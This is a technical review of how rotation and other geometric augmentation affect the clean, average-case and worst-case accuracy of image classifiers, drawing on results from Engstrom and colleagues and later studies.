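# Rotation and geometric augmentation as a defence against orientation failures in vision models

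## Rotated images, data augmentation and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bell". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. Most of those photographs are upright because people tend to hold their cameras level, and rotating a picture often changes the label the classifier returns. Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, printed seven photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images, and photographed each printout at twelve angles, 30 degrees apart. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled 57% of the 84 new photographs correctly. It recognised a bell only when the bell was upright. It recognised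 a dog at most angles but failed between 150 and 240 degrees, when the dog was roughly upside down. In *Uncertainty in AI* (2023), the same network labelled an upside-down teddy bear "cowboy hat", probably because the skateboard under the bear's feet was now at the top of the picture.

The simplest remedy is geometric augmentation, which transforms the training images by rotation, skew, shift, scaling or flipping while keeping their labels. Standard training recipes already do some of this. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2017) takes as its baseline the ordinary ImageNet recipe, which randomly flips photographs left to right, crops them and varies their colours, but does not rotate them. Whether adding rotation makes a model reliable on tilted pictures depends a good deal on what counts as reliable, and also on details of how the computer rotates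 an image.

### What a transform does to the pixels

Give every pixel a position (u, v), counted from the centre of the image. A geometric transform is a rule that sends each position to a new one. For a rotation by an angle θ the rule is

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

The four coefficients make up the rotation matrix, whose rows are (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Take a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre, (100, 0), and turn it by 30 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so the point goes to (86.6, 50), still 100 pixels from the centre. (The turn looks anticlockwise if v counts upwards and clockwise if v counts downwards, as it does in most image files.)

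The other transforms have simpler rules. A shift adds a constant to each coordinate, giving (u + a, v + b). A left-right flip gives (−u, v), and scaling multiplies both coordinates by the same number. A skew, or shear, gives (u + kv, v), which slides every row sideways in proportion to its height. With k = 0.2, the point (0, 100) moves to (20, 100) and a square becomes a leaning parallelogram. Unlike rotation, skew does not preserve all lengths and angles. Programs often apply several transforms in sequence. Engstrom and colleagues, for instance, rotate each image about its centre and then shift it.

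But (86.6, 50) is not on the pixel grid, so software applies the rule in reverse. For each pixel of the new image, it computes the corresponding position in the old image and reads off a brightness there. The new pixel at (100, 0) came from (86.6, −50), which lies between two old pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, blends the nearest pixels according to how close they are, in this case 40% of the pixel at 86 and 60% of the pixel at 87. In general, it blends four neighbours. This blurs the rotated image slightly, and the blur matters more when the image is only 32 pixels wide.

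A bigger problem is that a square image turned by 30 degrees no longer fits its frame. About 15% of the image falls outside, and the same share of the frame is left empty. At 45 degrees the figure is 17%. The gaps are commonly filled with black pixels or a mirror image of the nearby content. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with one kind of fill and tested them with the other, accuracy dropped significantly. A poor score on rotated images might therefore, in principle, be caused mainly by black gaps or missing corners rather than by orientation.

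Researchers control for this in different ways. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their tests on images with a wide black margin, so that no content could leave the frame, and the classifiers still failed. Tuggener and colleagues blacked out everything outside a centred circle in all their images, including upright ones, so that every picture had the same outline at every angle. Their printouts are a small but more direct check, because they were turned by hand, without interpolation.

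Rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees avoid all three problems. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so (u, v) goes to (−v, u). Every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position and a square image keeps its outline, so nothing has to be blended, cut off or filled in. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, perform these rotations by swapping rows with columns and flipping, which leaves no easily detectable trace. With the rotation by 0 degrees, they form the quarter-turn group, or C4, in which applying any two rotations in succession gives one of the four. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, chose C4 to avoid these problems. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, did the same for their tests on photographs, where blank padding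 could have confounded the results.

The drawback of quarter-turns is that they omit small tilts, even though a photograph tilted by 10 degrees is far more common than one lying on its side. They may also miss the hardest angles. In ImageNet tests by Tuggener and colleagues, convolutional networks trained on upright images did worst at 135 and 225 degrees, although resampling blur may account for some of that drop.

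### Training on transformed images

Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that is small when f gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training adjusts f to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Augmented training replaces each image's loss with an average over random transforms g of that image:

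(1/n) Σ E[L(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)]

where E stands for the average over g. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, call this quantity the augmented risk. Computing the average exactly is easy for four quarter-turns and impossible for a continuous range of angles, so in practice the training program draws a few random transforms of each image, often a single fresh one each time the image comes up, and lets the average emerge over many passes. The transforms need not form a group. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way do not, since two turns of 20 degrees make 40, and the formula works all the same.

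Suppose an image has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 2.7 and 0.1 at the four quarter-turns. Ordinary training uses only the upright loss of 0.1, so the image barely changes the network. Augmented training uses the average, 0.75, most of which comes from the upside-down copy. But four equal losses of 0.75 would give the same average, and a network can reach a fairly low average while doing badly at one angle. Lyle and colleagues make the general point that minimising the augmented risk does not by itself produce a function that treats all the copies alike.

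Geometric augmentation assumes that the transform doesn't change the correct label. This holds for "dog", but for handwritten digits it depends on the angle. A 6 rotated by 30 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it becomes a 9. A flip or a quarter-turn changes the meaning of an arrow sign. Keeping the original label when the meaning changes trains the network on wrong labels, and more training reinforces the errors.

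Such errors are easy to overlook when an image comes with text. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that marks the region of a picture altered by a written editing instruction. Its training flipped half the images left to right without changing the instructions, so about 2.9% of training samples could end up with an instruction that named the wrong side. Skipping the flip for those samples modestly improved agreement with human-drawn masks on both datasets tested. *Augment the Pairs* (2023) addresses the same problem in phrase grounding, the task of matching phrases in a caption to regions of the image. Swapping "left" and "right" in the caption introduces errors of its own, and one of the paper's proposed rules is not to flip the image when either word occurs. A quarter-turn would do more damage than a flip, since it turns "left of" into "above" or "below".

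A further assumption is easily confused with this one. The theory of Lyle and colleagues requires that a rotated image, with its label, be exactly as likely to occur as the original. Photographs of dogs keep their labels when rotated but don't meet this requirement, because upside-down dogs are rare. This unevenness is called the dataset's orientation bias. Hölzl and colleagues measured it by training a second classifier to distinguish untouched images from images rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees. Its accuracy was 50.2% on microscope slides of tissue, no better than chance, and 87.6% on photographs of aircraft. The aircraft score is about the highest possible, because a quarter of the random "rotations" are by zero degrees and leave the image unchanged.

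### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

An image's orbit is the set of all its transformed copies. Under C4 an orbit normally has four members, but a picture that looks the same after a quarter-turn, such as a centred plain disc, has an orbit of one. A classifier is invariant if it gives the same output for every member of an orbit, that is, if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g. A classifier can be invariant without being accurate, for example if it labels every picture "dog".

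Equivariance means that a network's output, or one of its internal layers, changes in a fixed and predictable way when the input rotates. A program that outlines the dog in a photograph should be equivariant, since turning the photograph should turn the outline with it. Hölzl and colleagues built a network whose final features come in four blocks, one for each quarter-turn. Rotating the input by 90 degrees moves the contents of each block to the next, and those of the last block to the first. This preserves the orientation, so later layers can still use it. The sum of the four blocks is invariant, meaning it is the same for all four orientations of the input, so it doesn't retain the orientation.

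Qiu and colleagues use "equivariance" in a looser sense than the mathematical one, to mean a model's ability both to recognise that two images share their content and to identify the transform between them.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the ordinary, untransformed test set. Average-case accuracy is accuracy when each test image undergoes one random transform from a stated range. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every transform tested in that range. An invented example with ten images and the four quarter-turns shows how far apart they can lie:

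| Images | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Right at all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 to 7 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 8 and 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| Share right | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Clean accuracy is 90%, from the upright column. The model gets 28 of the 40 combinations of image and angle right, so average-case accuracy is 70%, though a single run with randomly drawn angles may score higher or lower. Worst-case accuracy is 40%, because the model gets only images 1 to 4 right at every angle. This is lower than the 50% accuracy at the worst single angle because different images fail at different angles. Image 10, for example, is wrong at every angle except upside down.

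Real measurements show the same gap. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet classifier that had 76% accuracy on unmodified images. Under modest rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 63% on average and 31% in the worst case. The average is the relevant figure for someone sorting a pile of carelessly scanned photographs, while the worst case matters to someone who expects an opponent to pick the angle, or whose camera will see the same object from many angles and must never misread it.

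Worst-case accuracy also depends on how thorough the search is, and adding more angles to a test can only lower it. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 rotations, 7 horizontal shifts and 7 vertical shifts, or 1,519 transforms per image. This brute-force search is feasible because a rotation and a shift together involve only three numbers. They also tried a search that needs less computation, following the gradient of the loss towards worse transforms. It missed many of the failures because the loss has many local peaks where such a search gets stuck. The angles that fool a classifier on a given image often fall in separate ranges, with correctly classified angles in between. A test that samples only ten random transforms per image therefore gives an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy over the full grid. Scores from different rotation ranges, such as 30 degrees either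 way and the full circle, are not comparable.

### Wrong because of the rotation, or unable to name it

These accuracy figures measure robustness, meaning whether the model still gives the right answer when the picture is turned. Recognising how the picture has been turned is a different ability, called orientation recognition. Gidaris and colleagues trained networks on orientation recognition alone, with the four quarter-turns as the possible answers, so that the networks would learn useful visual features without human labels. The task has a right answer only if the picture has a recognisable "up", which an image of a lone round object lacks.

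A model may recognise a rotated object without being able to tell how far it has been turned, or the reverse. Rotation never changes a perfectly invariant classifier's answer, so the classifier is fully robust in that sense, but its output carries no information about the angle. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that several models that answer questions about images nearly always recognise an upright picture as upright but cannot reliably tell a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree one. That result does not show that the models would misname the objects in the same pictures. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that models were better at judging whether two images contained the same object than whether one was a rotated version of the other.

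By contrast, ResNet-50 mislabelled the bell at every tilt. Yet a small add-on network, which Tuggener and colleagues trained to estimate the angle from ResNet-50's internal features, put all but one of the bell and dog photographs the right way up.

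## What random rotation in training does for average and worst-case accuracy

Training on randomly rotated images usually raises average-case accuracy. Its effect on worst-case accuracy ranges from very large to almost none, depending on the dataset and details of the set-up. The standard reference is still Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, published in 2017 and revised in 2019 under the title *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

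The experiments used three sets of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 network. Images could be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), with black pixels filling the gaps. The worst-case test tried every combination of 31 rotations, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 775 transforms.

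The table gives results for ordinary training, augmentation with random transforms from the same range, and worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transforms of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | random transforms | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
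| MNIST | worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | random transforms | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | random transforms | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Plain augmentation nearly solves the problem on digits. On CIFAR-10, almost any thorough search can fool a classifier trained without augmentation, while one trained with it still classifies more than half the images correctly under such a search. On ImageNet, augmentation raises average-case accuracy by 5 points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, while clean accuracy drops by 10.

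The ImageNet result looks less like a failure to learn once the drop in accuracy on untouched images is separated out. The grid includes the untouched image, so every image that the network gets wrong upright also counts as a worst-case failure. With ordinary training, the network got 44.5% of the test images right when untouched but wrong under some other transform (76.0% clean accuracy minus 31.4% worst-case accuracy, before rounding). Augmentation made predictions more stable, cutting that share to 33.1%, but it also raised the error rate on untouched images by 10 percentage points, so worst-case accuracy barely changed.

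Engstrom and colleagues also tested rotations and shifts separately on ImageNet. Augmentation raised worst-case accuracy slightly under rotation alone, from 45.0% to 47.3%, but lowered it under shifts alone, from 60.4% to 45.7%, even though the training images included random shifts. A network trained without the random cropping in the usual ImageNet recipe scored almost the same on shifts, 45.2%, so the augmented run may have lost the benefit of cropping. Worst-of-10 training over the same range of transforms reached 61.2% on shifts, so the range itself can't be the cause of the drop. The 32.9% is better read as the outcome of one training recipe than as a limit on what rotation augmentation can do for ImageNet.

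Widening the training range to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts, while testing on the original range, raised worst-case accuracy a little, to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.9% on ImageNet. Training networks to withstand tiny adversarial changes to individual pixels did not make them robust to rotations and shifts. These networks scored 1.2% on the MNIST grid, far below the ordinary network, and 6.0% on CIFAR-10.

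### Errors cluster on certain images

The CIFAR-10 network trained with random transforms classifies 91.1% of images correctly when each is rotated once at random, and 76.3% correctly at all 31 grid angles. If its errors at different angles were independent, only about 6% of images (0.911^31) would be classified correctly at every angle. The errors must therefore fall repeatedly on the same images.

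A simple identity shows how concentrated they are:

average error = (share of images that fail somewhere) × (average share of angles at which those images fail)

For the augmented network, the average error is 8.9%, and 23.7% of images fail at one or more angles. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 37%, so an image that fails at any angle typically fails at about 11 or 12 of the 31. (This treats random angles and grid angles as interchangeable, which is close enough here.) For the ordinary network, the average error is 24.6%, 75.3% of images fail at one or more angles, and the ratio is 33%. Rotation training therefore made far fewer images fail, but those that did fail did so at a similar share of angles.

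Neither average nor worst-case accuracy predicts the other. With an average error of 10%, worst-case accuracy could be 90%, if a tenth of the images fail at every angle, or zero, if every image fails at a tenth of the angles. Adding shifts to the search moves the results towards the second case. Over all 775 transforms, the augmented CIFAR-10 network has almost the same average error, 9.1%, but 41.1% of the images now fail under at least one transform, and those images fail under about 22% of the transforms on average.

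### Training on the worst of ten

Ordinary augmentation spends much of its effort on copies that the network already classifies correctly. Worst-of-k training tries to spend it on the others. In the version that Engstrom and colleagues used, with k = 10, each use of a training image goes like this:

1. Draw ten transforms at random from the allowed range and apply each to the image.
2. Run the network on all ten copies and compute the loss of each (ten forward passes).
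3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Compute how the network's weights should change to reduce that one loss (one backward pass), and change them.

The quantity to minimise is no longer an average over transforms but

(1/n) Σ E[max(L(f(g₁xᵢ), yᵢ), …, L(f(g₁₀xᵢ), yᵢ))]

where g₁ to g₁₀ are the ten random transforms. Take again the image with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 2.7 and 0.1 at the four quarter-turns. Augmented training works on the average of 0.75. Ten random draws from those four copies miss the upside-down one only 6% of the time, so worst-of-10 training almost always works on the 2.7. Its weakness is narrow failures. If 1% of the transforms fool the network on some image, ten draws miss all of them 90% of the time, and the network gets to practise on that failure only once in every ten passes through the data.

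An ordinary training step has one forward and one backward pass. If both passes take equally long, a step with ten forward passes and one backward pass takes 11/2 = 5.5 times as long. Engstrom and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly a factor of six. A full grid search at each step would multiply the time by hundreds.

Training on harder images raised worst-case accuracy over plain augmentation by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on ImageNet. More surprisingly, the ImageNet network recovered all of its clean accuracy, although harder training images might have been expected to reduce accuracy on upright pictures more than easier ones. This is another reason to suspect a problem with the plain augmentation run.

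Two other papers from 2020 help explain the recovery, since they use much the same selection rule to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, uses 16 transforms, including rotation, shear and colour changes. For each ImageNet photograph, they made eight copies, each with two randomly chosen transforms, and trained on the four with the highest losses. Clean accuracy was 79.1%, against 77.6% for RandAugment, which picks from a similar list at random. They estimated that their method needed about 1.5 times as much computation as RandAugment on CIFAR-10. *MaxUp* presents training on the highest-loss copy out of several random ones as a general remedy for overfitting. For small random noise, this is approximately equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on steep changes in the loss.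 Neither result isolates the effect of rotation, but both are evidence that training on the hardest copies does not always reduce clean accuracy.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeats the original experiment most closely. It used a different network (ResNet-32) but the same range of transforms and the same 775-point grid, and averaged results over five training runs. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 58.3% with random transforms and 71.2% with worst-of-10 training. The last two are within about 2 points of the original figures. The corresponding accuracies were 5.1%, 28.5% and 38.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 18.9%, 82.6% and 90.4% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The ranking of the three methods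 is therefore reliable on small images.

They then added a penalty, or regulariser, for giving different outputs to two copies of the same image. The loss for an image becomes

L(f(x), y) + λ D(f(gx), f(x))

where D measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary augmentation asks only that each copy get the right label. The penalty also asks that the copies agree. With a single random transform per image, it raised CIFAR-10 worst-case accuracy from 58.3% to 73.5%, more than worst-of-10 training achieved without it and at a fraction of the computing cost. Combining a penalty with a search for bad transforms gave between 75% and 79%, depending on the penalty and the search. Yang and colleagues chose λ by looking at accuracy on the test grid, which flatters these numbers somewhat, though the penalty helped over a wide range of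 λ.

They also tested the original paper's conjecture that a better search for bad transforms during training would bring further gains. Going from ten draws to twenty raised worst-case accuracy only slightly, from 77.3% to 77.5% with one version of the penalty and from 75.9% to 76.8% with another.

### Why following the gradient finds so few failures

Ten random draws seem a crude way to look for a bad transform. The standard way to find adversarial changes to individual pixels is to compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take repeated small steps in that direction. The same method can be used to search for rotations and shifts, because the loss changes smoothly with the angle and with the horizontal and vertical shifts.

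Gradient search is a poor way to find transforms that fool the network. Engstrom and colleagues gave it 200 steps per image and full access to the network, but the ordinary ImageNet classifier still scored 63.1%, almost the same as its 63.4% on a single random transform. Ten random tries lowered the score to 47.8%, and grid search lowered it to 31.4%. The ImageNet network trained with augmentation scored 66.1% under the gradient attack, slightly higher than on untouched images.

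Such a search gets stuck at local peaks of the loss. This does less harm when the search changes pixels, because there are thousands of them to change and different searches tend to reach peaks of similar height. When the search can vary only an angle and two shifts, many of the peaks are low, and a search that reaches one can't move on to a higher one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but there are also large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction.

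Gradient search works better for choosing training transforms than for testing robustness. Yang and colleagues chose training transforms with five gradient steps, and the network reached 69.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid, nearly as good as worst-of-10 training. Testing the same network with a gradient search gave 89.9%, an overestimate of 20 points. A paper that tests robustness to rotation only with a gradient attack has therefore probably measured very little.

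### Voting over random copies

If a network is usually right on randomly transformed images, its predictions can be combined by a vote at test time. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly transformed copies of each image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image width, and returned the most common label. Training stays the same, but the computation for each prediction grows with the number of copies.

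Voting across rotated copies of a picture helps when the network misclassifies it only within a narrow range of angles. If the network is wrong at 20 degrees but right at 12 and 27, it classifies most of the copies correctly, so the vote gives the right answer. But voting doesn't correct the mistake when the network is wrong at most angles. And since someone may already have turned the picture by 30 degrees, some copies end up at 45 degrees, outside the training range.

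On the ImageNet grid, voting raised accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% for the ordinary network, from 32.9% to 44.5% for the augmented one, and from 52.8% to 56.5% for the worst-of-10 network, the best ImageNet result in the paper. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.5%, also came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training, over the wider 40-degree range. But voting is no substitute for rotation training. It lowered the ordinary MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8% and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 12 points, because it replaced upright pictures with tilted ones that the network had not been trained to classify.

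Shibata, Tanaka and Okutomi (2021), in *Geometric Data Augmentation Based on Feature Map Ensemble*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures turned by random multiples of 90 degrees. The network got 88.8% accuracy on test pictures turned the same way, and 91.6% when its scores were averaged over all four quarter-turns of each picture. Turning a picture by 90 degrees only reorders these four copies, so their average score stays the same. The 91.6% is therefore both the average and the worst-case accuracy over quarter-turns. Averaging over randomly turned copies does not guarantee this, because repeating the vote on the same picture with new random copies may give a different result.

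Random copies can provide a guarantee with more work. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds random noise to the angle or shift, takes a vote among the model's predictions, and uses the vote to calculate a range of transforms within which the answer cannot change. The method scales to ImageNet. Interpolation is the main complication. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

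### Black borders and low scores on untouched images

The augmented networks are less accurate on untouched pictures (66.0% on ImageNet and 90.0% on CIFAR-10) than on randomly transformed ones (68.6% and 90.9%). This is surprising because one would expect an upright, centred, complete photograph to be the easiest case.

During training, the networks hardly ever saw an unmodified photograph. The rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts were drawn from continuous ranges, and on ImageNet a draw within one degree and one pixel of the original occurs about once in 17,000. Nearly every training image had black wedges at its edges and a slight blur from interpolation, so an unmodified photograph, which has neither, is an unusual input for these networks.

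The effect of voting partly supports this interpretation. Voting raised the augmented network's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 66.0% to 72.4% by replacing each untouched picture with several that looked like the training images. It lowered the clean accuracy of the ordinary network, which had trained on unrotated pictures, from 76.0% to 73.2%.

Engstrom and colleagues have more direct evidence from CIFAR-10 that the borders matter. When they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the nearby content instead of black, the augmented network's clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.3% with black fill and 92.6% for ordinary training. This was also back above its accuracy on randomly transformed images, 91.1%. So most of the apparent loss in clean accuracy from training with rotation on CIFAR-10 came from the black corners.

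The fill affects robustness too. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test images with black borders and 40.6% on those with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders scored 41.5% on black borders and 54.0% on mirrored ones. Each network had evidently learned, in part, to handle one kind of edge. Alternating between the two fills during training largely fixed this, giving 57.0% on black borders and 52.6% on mirrored ones. A tilted camera leaves no gaps to fill, so anyone using rotation augmentation for real photographs has good reason to alternate fills too.

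One test put a wide black margin around every image, in both training and testing, so even the untouched pictures had black edges. On CIFAR-10, the networks then no longer scored higher on randomly transformed pictures than on untouched ones. On ImageNet they still did, with 67.8% accuracy on random transforms and 64.6% on untouched pictures. For the network trained on the wider range of transforms, the gap grew to 57.7% against 49.2%. Black edges therefore can't explain the ImageNet gap. Blur might, but no experiment in the paper isolates it.

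How much rotation training helps on ImageNet depends heavily on how the experimenter treats the image edges. In the same test, with the margin in place, the ordinary ImageNet network did much worse than before, with 46.6% accuracy in the average case and 15.4% in the worst case. Augmentation raised these to 67.8% and 28.5%. The worst-case gain was 13 points, compared with 1.5 in the main experiment.

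Keeping some training images unaltered is an easy precaution that can help protect clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images together with their worst-of-10 copies. Clean accuracy rose to 93.4%, above the 92.1% of ordinary training, but worst-case accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.1%.

### Newer and larger networks

None of the ImageNet networks above had more than about 1.3 million training photographs. Far more data, or a different design, might remove the weakness without deliberate rotation.

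In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested ResNets and vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. The largest training set had 300 million images. They applied a grid of 31 rotations up to 30 degrees and 81 shifts up to 16 pixels to a thousand ImageNet photographs, and every network was vulnerable. Transformers with patches 16 pixels wide did about as well as ResNets of similar size. Those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy, possibly because a small shift changes what falls into each large patch.

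Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, replaced the grid with a search that cannot get stuck at a local optimum. It treats the possible rotations, shifts and scalings as a box, tests the point at the centre, cuts the box into thirds and tests the new centres. It keeps cutting the pieces that could still contain a worse transform, without permanently discarding the others. If the network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast, the search will eventually converge on the worst transform. It takes a few seconds per image for ResNet-50. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, robustness rose with the number of parameters, and extra layers seemed to help more than wider ones. Larger networks are usually also more accurate on upright images, which may explain some of the correlation.

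A grid search can miss transforms that fool the network. When Yang and colleagues enlarged their grid from 775 to 7,500 transforms, the worst-case accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10 fell from 70.4% to 68.3%, so the coarse grid slightly overstates worst-case accuracy. For some networks, proofs can cover every angle in a range. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verification method that is fast enough to use during training, at 60 to 42,600 times the speed of earlier methods.

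More recent measurements mostly use a few fixed transforms, so they give no worst-case figure for a range of angles. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests how well DINOv2, a large model pre-trained without labels, marks out the objects in a photograph. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 on upright images and 0.456 after a quarter-turn, even though the test turned the model's features back upright before reading off the answer. Shifting the image, wrapping it around at the edges, had almost no effect (0.760). *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) compares several new network designs on flipped, quarter-turned and upside-down ImageNet pictures, without retraining. The paper's own design still loses some accuracy, but the least on average. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) does report worst-case accuracy for recent transformers, but only under shifts.

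All of these studies test networks trained with other recipes, and they show that scale and new designs have not removed the problem. None repeats the original comparison, which trained the same ImageNet network with and without rotation and tested both versions on the full grid, so none confirms or corrects the puzzling 32.9%.

### Skew and perspective

There is little evidence on skew, or shear. The grid experiments cover rotation and shift, and Wang and colleagues add scaling but not shear. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to prove that a network's answer stays the same under transforms that include shear, but only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

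Results for rotation should carry over only partly to skew, because training on rotations covers the rotation in a skew but not the change of shape. For example, a skew with k = 0.2 is the same as a rotation of 5.7 degrees combined with a stretch of about 10% along one diagonal and a squeeze of about 10% along the other.

*Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification* (2017) is the only study here that tests shear separately. It tried ten types of augmentation on scanned documents, one at a time and at several strengths, in 38 networks. Shear gave the best accuracy when each test page was classified once. The test pages were ordinary scans, so this result shows that shear is good general-purpose augmentation for documents, but not how well it protects against skewed pages. *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance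 and Robustness* (2019) did test on distorted images, of skin lesions and mammograms. Augmentation improved accuracy on both the original images and randomly distorted ones. The distortions mixed skew with rotation, scaling and perspective, so the effect of skew alone is unknown.

Perspective has had a proper ImageNet test. Chhipa, Chippa and colleagues (2024), in *Möbius Transform for Mitigating Perspective Distortions in Representation Learning*, imitated a camera looking from the left, right, top or bottom. They wrote each pixel position as a complex number z = x + iy and moved it to

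z′ = z / (cz + 1)

where the complex number c sets the direction and strength of the effect. If positions run from −1 to 1 and c is 0.2, the right edge at 1 moves in to 0.83 and the left edge at −1 moves out to −1.25. One side shrinks and the other grows, roughly as in a photograph taken from an angle.

An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on the normal test images to an average of 63.9% on the four distorted views, and a vision transformer fell from 81.1% to 74.1%. Chhipa and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with the distortion applied to varying shares of the training images. Accuracy on the distorted views was 72.5% when a fifth of the training images were distorted and 73.3% when three fifths were, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. When they distorted every training image, clean accuracy fell to 74.1% and accuracy on the distorted views fell to 71.8%. This fits the CIFAR-10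 finding that a network needs some unaltered training images.

These scores are averages over four fixed kinds of view, not worst-case scores, and the test distortions come from the same formula as the training distortions. That formula also preserves the angles at which lines cross, so a network that does well on these views may still fail on skewed images, where those angles change.

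## The cost on upright images

Training on rotated images can raise clean accuracy slightly, leave it unchanged or lower it by 15 points or more. Engstrom and colleagues measured a 10-point drop on ImageNet. The loss tends to be largest when the training set is small, the rotations cover the full circle and the images have an obvious top and bottom.

### Nine datasets

Hölzl and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network with 50 million parameters, on nine image collections of 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. They started each network from random weights and repeated each run with three random seeds. The ordinary version trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. A second version added random quarter-turns, and a third added rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

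They also trained two versions of their quarter-turn network, whose features come in four blocks, one for each orientation. In the equivariant version, the last layer takes the four blocks as separate inputs, so it can use the image's orientation. The invariant version first converts the blocks into numbers that are the same for all four orientations, so its output is also the same for all four.

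The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes, with the smallest training set first.

| Dataset | Ordinary | With quarter-turns | With rotations up to 30° | Invariant | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.1 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| Office-Home | 54.7 | 39.9 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 65.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.8 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 |
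| SUN397 | 35.8 | 25.1 | 32.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| MINC-2500 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Food-101 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| PCam | 83.2 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

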